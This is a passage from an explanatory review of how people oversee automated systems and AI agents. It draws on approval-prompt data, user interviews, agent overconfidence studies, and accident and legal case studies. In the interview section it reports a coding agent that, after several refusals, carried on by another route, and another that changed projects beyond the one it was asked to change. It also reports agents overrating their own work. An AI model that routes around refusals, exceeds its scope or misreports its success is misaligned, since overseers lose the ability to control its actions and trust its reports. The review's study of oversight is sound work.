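Most failures therefore happened before the programmers had any evidence to misread. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, many students opened the right readings but didn't take them in. The students knew which readings to open, while the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Someone who has run several tests can easily feel thorough even if none of them checked for the relevant problem.

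Some participants asked the agent to check its own code. The agent's approval is weak evidence that the code is correct, since agents overrate their work too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model that had finished a set of tasks predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was right, tended to make their estimates more realistic.

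Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a silent fault than their confidence ratings. They rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they didn't. The 16 people who fixed one silent fault but not the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. They may have felt more thorough because they had found something, but the question at least prompted people to think about what they had done. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished cases where participants fixed the fault from cases where they didn't.

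### What changed after participants saw their results

Between the rounds, participants saw whether their first three solutions had been right. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent faults (51.4%), up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. They made extra checks in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. Every participant saw their results, so practice on the first three tasks may explain some or all of the gain.

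Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence that calibration had improved. The gap between confidence and success narrowed only because success rose. Participants were still nearly as confident in solutions with an unfixed fault (3.94) as in solutions they had fixed (4.22), so their confidence remained a poor guide to which solutions needed rechecking.

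Three results give people little to learn from. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI that stated too much or too little confidence, even when its higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But they were learning to read the machine's confidence on one simple task, judging which colour of dot was most common. Learning how far to trust one's own checks of varied code is probably harder, which matters for training.

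A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are very small, since the 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six.

The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty, but the 9% rate is another reason to doubt that alertness simply wore off. Participants who hadn't yet encountered the visible failure in a round fixed about 39% of silent faults, and the rate should have returned to roughly that level if the failure's effect had only faded. The six people may have been weaker programmers, or the correct task may have reassured them more than usual. A larger study would be needed to determine the cause.

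### A clearer record of the agent's steps

A better record of an agent's work might show people what to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Each person judged eight answers that a web-browsing agent had found, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots. For the other four, they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Both lists linked to the relevant evidence.

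The table gives each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two displays measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary record | Clearer record | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

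With 48 judgements for each display, the gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements. The detailed figures imply that both were right answers that participants had rejected when using the ordinary record. Participants caught no more errors, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the clearer record, they were about as confident when the answer was right (4.71) as when it was wrong (4.82), so doubt was no longer a sign that an answer might be wrong.

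These results come from 12 people, and the confidence figures for missed errors come from only 11 judgements per display. The interval for that effect barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, since it treats judgements by the same person as independent. The time saved could also be due to chance. *HANSEL* (2026) tested another display of evidence for checking web agents, which did somewhat better. When the agent was wrong, people gave the correct final answer in 67.9% of cases with the display, compared with 60.7% without it. Later trials of approval screens are better evidence of how displays affect calibration.

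The way the lists were made may explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand but followed the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported meeting still received a green tick. Participants who went through the ticks were therefore checking the agent's answer against its own account. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

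## Usage records and interviews from systems in service

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the faults, so they knew which proposals people should have refused. Companies and public agencies have records of far more decisions, made by people in their actual jobs, but they seldom know which proposals were bad.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 AI agent systems in commercial use asked people to approve actions during a task. They take this as evidence that human participation makes agents more reliable. But a company might add prompts for other reasons, such as passing responsibility to the user, and a count of products doesn't measure how many bad actions users stop.

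### Prompts in Claude Code

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is higher than the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier post. Neither figure covers the many actions that ran without a prompt. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

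Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, whose scripts can do almost anything a shell command can. The post doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission, and in the second, about half did.

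The 97% approval rate leaves out the easiest approvals, because users can set rules that allow some actions automatically, and people who would approve everything can turn prompts off. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions that would normally need approval, the user's rules automatically allow 150 of them, and the user approves 97% of the other 50. More than 99% of the actions then go ahead.

As users gain experience, they give AI agents more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

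Anthropic suggests that experienced users no longer approve each action but watch the agent and step in when necessary. This would move them from the approval level to something like the veto level, though the agent doesn't pause to give them time to object. But people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier. Users also seem to interrupt mostly to get the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

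People were also less involved in harder work. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures come from Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether the companies' staff reviewed the work later.

Switching off approval prompts can go badly, though it can be sensible if the agent works in an isolated environment where it can't do much damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action (a few reports involved both). We can't use these numbers to estimate how risky it is to switch prompts off,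 because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

Plans may contain more to object to. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, and the steps are independent, the user will object to something in a 16-step plan 39% of the time. Equal attention to plans and commands could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

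Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, because work hasn't started and the user may only want a small change. Users can therefore reasonably reject a plan on weaker evidence of a fault than they would need to halt a task under way. Plans are easier to judge, too, because the agent writes them in ordinary language, while a command's effects may be hidden in a script. People who ask for a plan probably do so because they want to review it.

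So the gap doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly, although they may, and a 39% rejection rate doesn't prove that they reject the right plans. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. Anthropic could test both by asking experts to judge a sample of plans and commands without telling them what the user had decided.

### Harm in flagged sessions

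Anthropic tried to measure harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

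Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Under auto mode's automated checks, the figure was 2.4%. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is observational, and its main weakness is that it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 12. If they flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates of harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The gap comes entirely from the larger number of harmless sessions flagged in auto mode. This could happen if auto-mode sessions run longer and so contain more activity that looks suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report how many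 sessions it flagged in each mode, or what share of all sessions they were.

Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those in auto mode may have had safer tasks or better-protected systems. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed, because manual mode applies broad standing rules that let actions run without a prompt, while auto mode suspends them. If so, part of the gap comes from the rules rather than from people's answers to prompts.

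The grading could also favour auto mode. If the grading model sometimes mistakes a harmful action for one the user agreed to, as auto mode's classifier does, it will count the harm as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%.

The result points the same way as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, so auto mode may well be safer than relying on the average user to approve actions. But we can't estimate the difference from the flagged sessions. A better test would assign users to a mode at random and count serious harm across all their sessions.

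### What programmers say they look at

Usage records contain the answer to each prompt but not the reason for it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked programmers for their reasons. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work, half of them in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. They then based a survey on the interview findings, and 115 people completed it. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, which allowed more than one answer.

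| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file they name | 31.8% |
| I focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I look harder at writing, deleting or raising privileges | 76.6% |
| I look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

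Most respondents therefore seem to ration their attention, as the cost-of-checking theory predicts. They look for signs that a request is risky or doesn't fit the task, and spend less effort on the rest. This works well for a command that obviously deletes files, but badly for a request like the one in the auditor example, where the file name and recipient both look normal.

Interviewees gave several reasons for no longer checking requests. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person said there were too many to go through. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything. Others relaxed when the agent was confined to an isolated environment, a much better reason because isolation limits the damage from a bad approval.

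Salerno and colleagues therefore warn companies against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A tool that learns to approve whatever its user usually approves may turn a week of approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule.

The interviews also show a problem with counting refusals. One programmer refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but carried on by another route. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. In a usage record, each refusal would count as a person stopping the agent, even if the agent later achieved the same thing another way. Another programmer gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. In that case, the record would contain a single approval and no sign that anything went wrong.

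People can't report mistakes they didn't notice, so someone who approved a harmful command and never discovered the damage can honestly describe themselves as careful. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The two groups differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure overconfidence, but a conversation may bring out doubts that a tick-box doesn't.

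In Salerno's survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator rights. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and may think about permissions more than most users do. But Yan's participants often approved requests that crossed limits they had stated beforehand.

### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

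The time people take to decide can reveal more than their approval rate. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained internal records from the health insurer Cigna. Cigna's computer system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. When they didn't match, the system proposed refusing payment, and a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

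One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said that staff signed denials in batches, taking ten seconds to sign fifty. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this record is good evidence that the doctors weren't checking, whatever the share of wrong denials. But according to former employees, the doctors didn't see the patient's records, so they had no contrary evidence to neglect, and the case isn't good evidence of automation bias. Cigna had designed the process to save money on reviews, and it sent doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Extra checking would have added to Cigna's costs, while patients paid for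 the wrong denials.

Appeals give limited evidence of how many of the denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that appeals overturned about 80% of the denials that patients challenged in another part of Cigna's business. If both figures held for these claims, appeals would show that 4% of all denials were wrong and 1% were right, and leave 95% untested. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 4% to 99%. It is probably well below 80%, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the records aren't enough to narrow it further.

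### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is to be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers left the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation. The figure comes from a 2014 study, but officials gave the New York Times about the same number a decade later, for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

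The 95% figure is a poor measure of officers' agreement with the system. Officers can raise a score but not lower it, so one who thinks a score is too high has to leave it unchanged. They also supply the answers that produce the score, so they may use some of their judgement in those answers rather than in overriding the result.

Unlike most approval records, VioGén's include what happened afterward. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm. The Times also found the scores of 98 women killed by partners or former partners, and 55 of those scores had been negligible or low.

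Even so, it's hard to say which scores officers should have rejected. If a low score means a 14% chance of another attack, then some women with accurate low scores will be attacked. The scores are also somewhat informative, since about 83% of active cases had a negligible or low score, compared with 56% of the women in the homicide reviews. Women with higher scores were therefore over-represented among those killed, even though they got more protection. Spain's interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

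Individual cases can show whether officers missed evidence they could have obtained. In January 2022, police accepted a low score for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that police never interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the questioning. The completed questionnaire lacked the most useful evidence, so an officer who looked only at it might have had no reason to doubt the score. A police union said some officers each had more than 100 women to protect, so trust in the system may not be the main reason for such gaps.

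### Child-welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare record of which machine proposals were wrong. Call screeners there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. It marks the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which screeners can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

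For a time, database errors caused the tool to treat some information about families as missing, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made, using data on 11,802 reports.

Screeners investigated only 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They therefore declined 43% of the mistaken recommendations and at most 34% of the correct ones. The difference is modest, but screeners needed permission to decline and still did so far more often than users of Claude Code or VioGén.

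They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

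The screeners may have avoided errors without noticing that any score was wrong, by judging each report much as they had before the tool arrived. But they weren't ignoring the tool. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners succeeded because they heard the original call, could look up the family's records themselves, where the information was still correct, and had learned to do the job without a score. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who failed to correct an algorithm's worst predictions, had neither the extra information nor the experience. Since the screeners had both, the county's data can't separate the effects of the two. Newer staff who have always worked with the tool might do worse.

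*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes interviews in which the county's screeners said they had received little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved in ways they didn't expect, and they made a shared game of working out how it reached its scores. Distrust could explain why they overrode the tool so often. But distrust alone would have led them to reject correct and mistaken recommendations equally often, so they must also have known something about the families that the faulty scores left out.

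## Accident investigations and legal requirements

After a serious accident with an automated system, investigators often recommend clearer information and better training for its operators. The European Union's AI Act now requires forms of both. How strongly accidents support these remedies depends on what the operators were doing, what investigators recommended and whether anyone later measured the effect.

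Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and offer similar degrees of automation. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode (the approval level), the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (the veto level), it fires unless an operator stops it. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. The Navy preferred to have several qualified sailors identify each contact.

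### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after getting no reply to the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

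Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the Patriot incidents an operator confirmed a wrongly identified target while the system was in semi-automatic mode. They probably mean the Tornado, since Patriot shot down only one other aircraft, and that launch was automatic.

The battery's crew approved an unsafe action, but the evidence that they did so because of automation bias is weaker. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, and the battery hadn't received the codes for one of the two friendly signals. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the aircraft had really been a missile.

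In the second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, an officer approved a launch without meaning to. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to get a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order released a missile, which killed the pilot. The officer either didn't know the system was in that mode or forgot under pressure.

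Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports on a study of the shootdowns by Army psychologists. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training never included this information. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills", and the unit culture encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed the decline of other skills to 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

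Crews also needed to know how often a proposal to fire would be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine engagements of enemy missiles. If Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would propose firing on about four friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles, so nearly a third of its proposals would be wrong. An operator who had heard only that the system correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights would be far too confident in each proposal. Two of the 11 actual Patriot engagements by US units were mistakes.

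The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. Hawley's team also wanted more expert crews. An operational test of upgraded software, which a unit trained for in 2005 and 2006, came closest to measuring the effect of these changes. Mistaken shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the unit's training had many of the old faults, so the test couldn't show whether the recommended training would have helped.

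By 2017, the Army had added similar incidents to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley writes that the Army hadn't lengthened the training much, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. These observations don't include error rates from before and after the changes.

### A crew that didn't use good data

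In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the AEGIS system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the crew had misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. AEGIS had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

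Sailors identified the aircraft, an officer passed their reports to the captain, and the captain decided to fire, so no one was approving a machine's proposal. The officer could have checked the altitude on the console directly ahead but relied on the sailors, saying afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them." Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS had identified the aircraft as civilian, but according to the official investigation, AEGIS couldn't identify aircraft types and the crew had to do that.

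The investigators thought the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. A general warning against trusting automation would therefore have prepared the crew poorly for this case. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 Navy manual that warned sailors about faulty identification equipment as evidence of the Navy's more sceptical approach, but it was published after the shootdown, so it can't show how the crew had trained.

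The investigators judged the ship's training adequate overall but found that the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced. They recommended showing altitude on the large shared screen, reviewing how operators learned to use the identification equipment, and studying the effects of stress. They also suggested exercises in which some of the approaching drones flew like airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned psychological testing for AEGIS operators.

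The Vincennes and another naval incident led the Navy to start a research programme. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe it in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* and report that several kinds of training improved performance. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) built a new display for the same programme and describe it in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. This work could test whether officers performed better in exercises, but not whether ships at sea fired at fewer wrong targets.

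### Airliners, and a warning system in cars

Kahn and colleagues also compare Airbus and Boeing. Airbus flight computers have hard limits, which block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limits. Airbus's hard limits reverse the approval level, because the pilot proposes an action and the machine can block it. Both companies have good safety records, so the comparison doesn't show that either the person or the machine should always have final authority.

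In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS acted without pilots' approval. They could override it, but Boeing had told them too little about it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots hadn't reacted as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that safety assessments account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software and regulators required simulator training. Because both changes were made together, later safety records can't show how much the training helped.

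The Airbus accident they examine is the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed measurements, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft amid many alerts. The crew were flying by hand at that point, not approving or vetoing a machine's proposals. French investigators recommended regular practice in flying by hand and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. That training makes sense for a sudden handover, but judging a stream of mostly good proposals is a different skill.

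Tesla's driver-assistance system is a closer example of a remedy based on warnings. The driver supervises while the car steers, which is nearer the veto level. In the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts. After a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software. The update added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on drivers, but no training. Four months later, the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that the update's effect was still unclear.

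### What a single accident can show

An accident proves that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can reveal conditions that nobody had noticed. Neither can show how often the failure occurs or which remedy would prevent the most harm. The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including broad classification criteria, firing doctrine and training, and the faulty transponder. Correcting any one of several of these factors might have saved the aircraft.

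Investigators also choose which factors to emphasise. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed procedure but counted the rules among the causes. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" when he presented the inquiry's findings.

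People with the same evidence can disagree about how much one mistake contributed to an accident. In the Vincennes investigation, the regional commander wrote that the false report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal" to the captain's decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the report was unlikely to have determined that decision, since the aircraft was approaching, hadn't answered warnings and had taken off from an airfield that the military also used.

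The reason for the false report is also uncertain. The official investigators thought it most likely that stress had led a sailor to see what he expected, but they allowed that someone might have read out the distance as the altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, suggests that AEGIS may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US aircraft that was landing, so that a sailor who looked up the old number would have seen a descent. Training under stress might help prevent the first kind of error, a clearer display the second, and an alert about renumbered tracks the third.

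*Machine Failing* also points out that the official report mentions the captain over 70 times but never RCA, the company that developed AEGIS. In the 1970s, an RCA engineer had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Without one, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times. Boards of inquiry usually consist of military operators, who may be reluctant to blame senior officials for the systems they bought. Their reports may therefore make training look more important than design.

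Accident reports also leave out cases where trusting the machine was right. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board called the missile defence a substantial success. Slower, more doubtful crews might not have shot down the Tornado, but they might also have let a missile through.

A period without accidents after a reform does not prove that the reform worked. If a type of accident happens once in ten years on average, there is a 37% chance of ten years without one even if the reform had no effect.

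### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to ensure that staff understand AI well enough for their work |
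| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Give deployers instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and remain aware of automation bias |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

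Article 13 requires that the deployer receive general information about the system, but it does not require that the approver be told about risks. A deployer could have excellent instructions while its staff approve proposals from a screen that mentions no risks.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm 16%. The benefit shrinks if both people tend to misjudge the same faces, or if the second person defers to the first.

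Article 4 has applied since February 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. The final amending law determines which dates and duties bind companies. On either timetable, the high-risk rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they reduce unsafe approvals.

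General-purpose programming agents mostly fall outside the high-risk categories, so the Act asks little about their permission prompts. It also excludes military systems.

### Rules that count approval as a safeguard

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires a special review by senior officials for many autonomous weapons. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator's choice of target takes the place of that review. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training that covers what the system can and can't do.

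Hawley is sceptical of such rules. Air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but he writes that officials often treat this as little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Green argues that people generally can't do the oversight these policies assign them, and that requiring it can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty algorithm and shifting blame for its errors to the person who approved them. Green would instead require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence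 supports the proposed oversight.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that a person may have a role in an automated decision for reasons other than catching errors, such as explaining the decision or treating someone with dignity. A person who is poor at catching errors can still serve those purposes. But if a law doesn't state the purpose, a company can't tell what skills the person needs or whether the arrangement is working.

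Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a similar criticism of the AI Act in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They object that the Act asks providers to enable awareness of automation bias, when the bias also depends on the system's design and on where and how people use it. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because if an approver has taken a course on automation bias and still accepts a bad proposal, it isn't clear whether the provider, the deployer or the approver has failed.

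Defenders of the Act can reply that it also places duties on providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to build oversight measures into the system where feasible, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority and support as well as training. A company that gave approvers 1.2 seconds per case, the average time Cigna's doctors spent, would struggle to argue that it had met those duties.

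Some critics think staffing comes too late to solve the problem. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. The loss of the F/A-18 supports this, since commanders had tried to add a human check to a system that wasn't designed for it. But the Army and Navy ran similar systems very differently, which suggests that organisations can still make important choices after they buy one.

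The defenders describe the law well, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands. A company can provide clear instructions, trained staff and a working stop button without knowing what share of bad proposals its approvers catch. It could measure that share in a test with planted faults, but only if the approvers tested have the same training and workload as its regular staff.

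## Trials of showing approvers the risks

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of risk communication for approvers. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Everyone judged 12 proposals from an AI agent, six of them bad, in tasks involving email, shared documents and purchasing.

The *plain prompt* briefly described the action. The *detailed prompt* added particulars such as the exact file and recipient. The *full log* also quoted the restriction the user had set at the start and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. The *consequence screen* contained the same facts as the full log and connected them in a short statement just above the buttons. In the auditor case, approvers read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it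 would transfer the file to the auditor. The statement didn't call this a violation, so approvers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | Full log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Good proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
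| Workload, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The last two rows are calculated from each group's pooled decisions. People shown more information were better at telling bad proposals from good ones (a higher d′) and needed less evidence of a fault before refusing (a lower *c*).

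The lower criterion accounts for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. If people with the plain prompt had become as ready to refuse as those with the consequence screen, but no better at telling good proposals from bad, they would have approved about 33% of the bad proposals and 79% of the good ones. If they had become better at telling them apart but no more ready to refuse, they would have approved about 45% of the bad proposals and 95% of the good ones.

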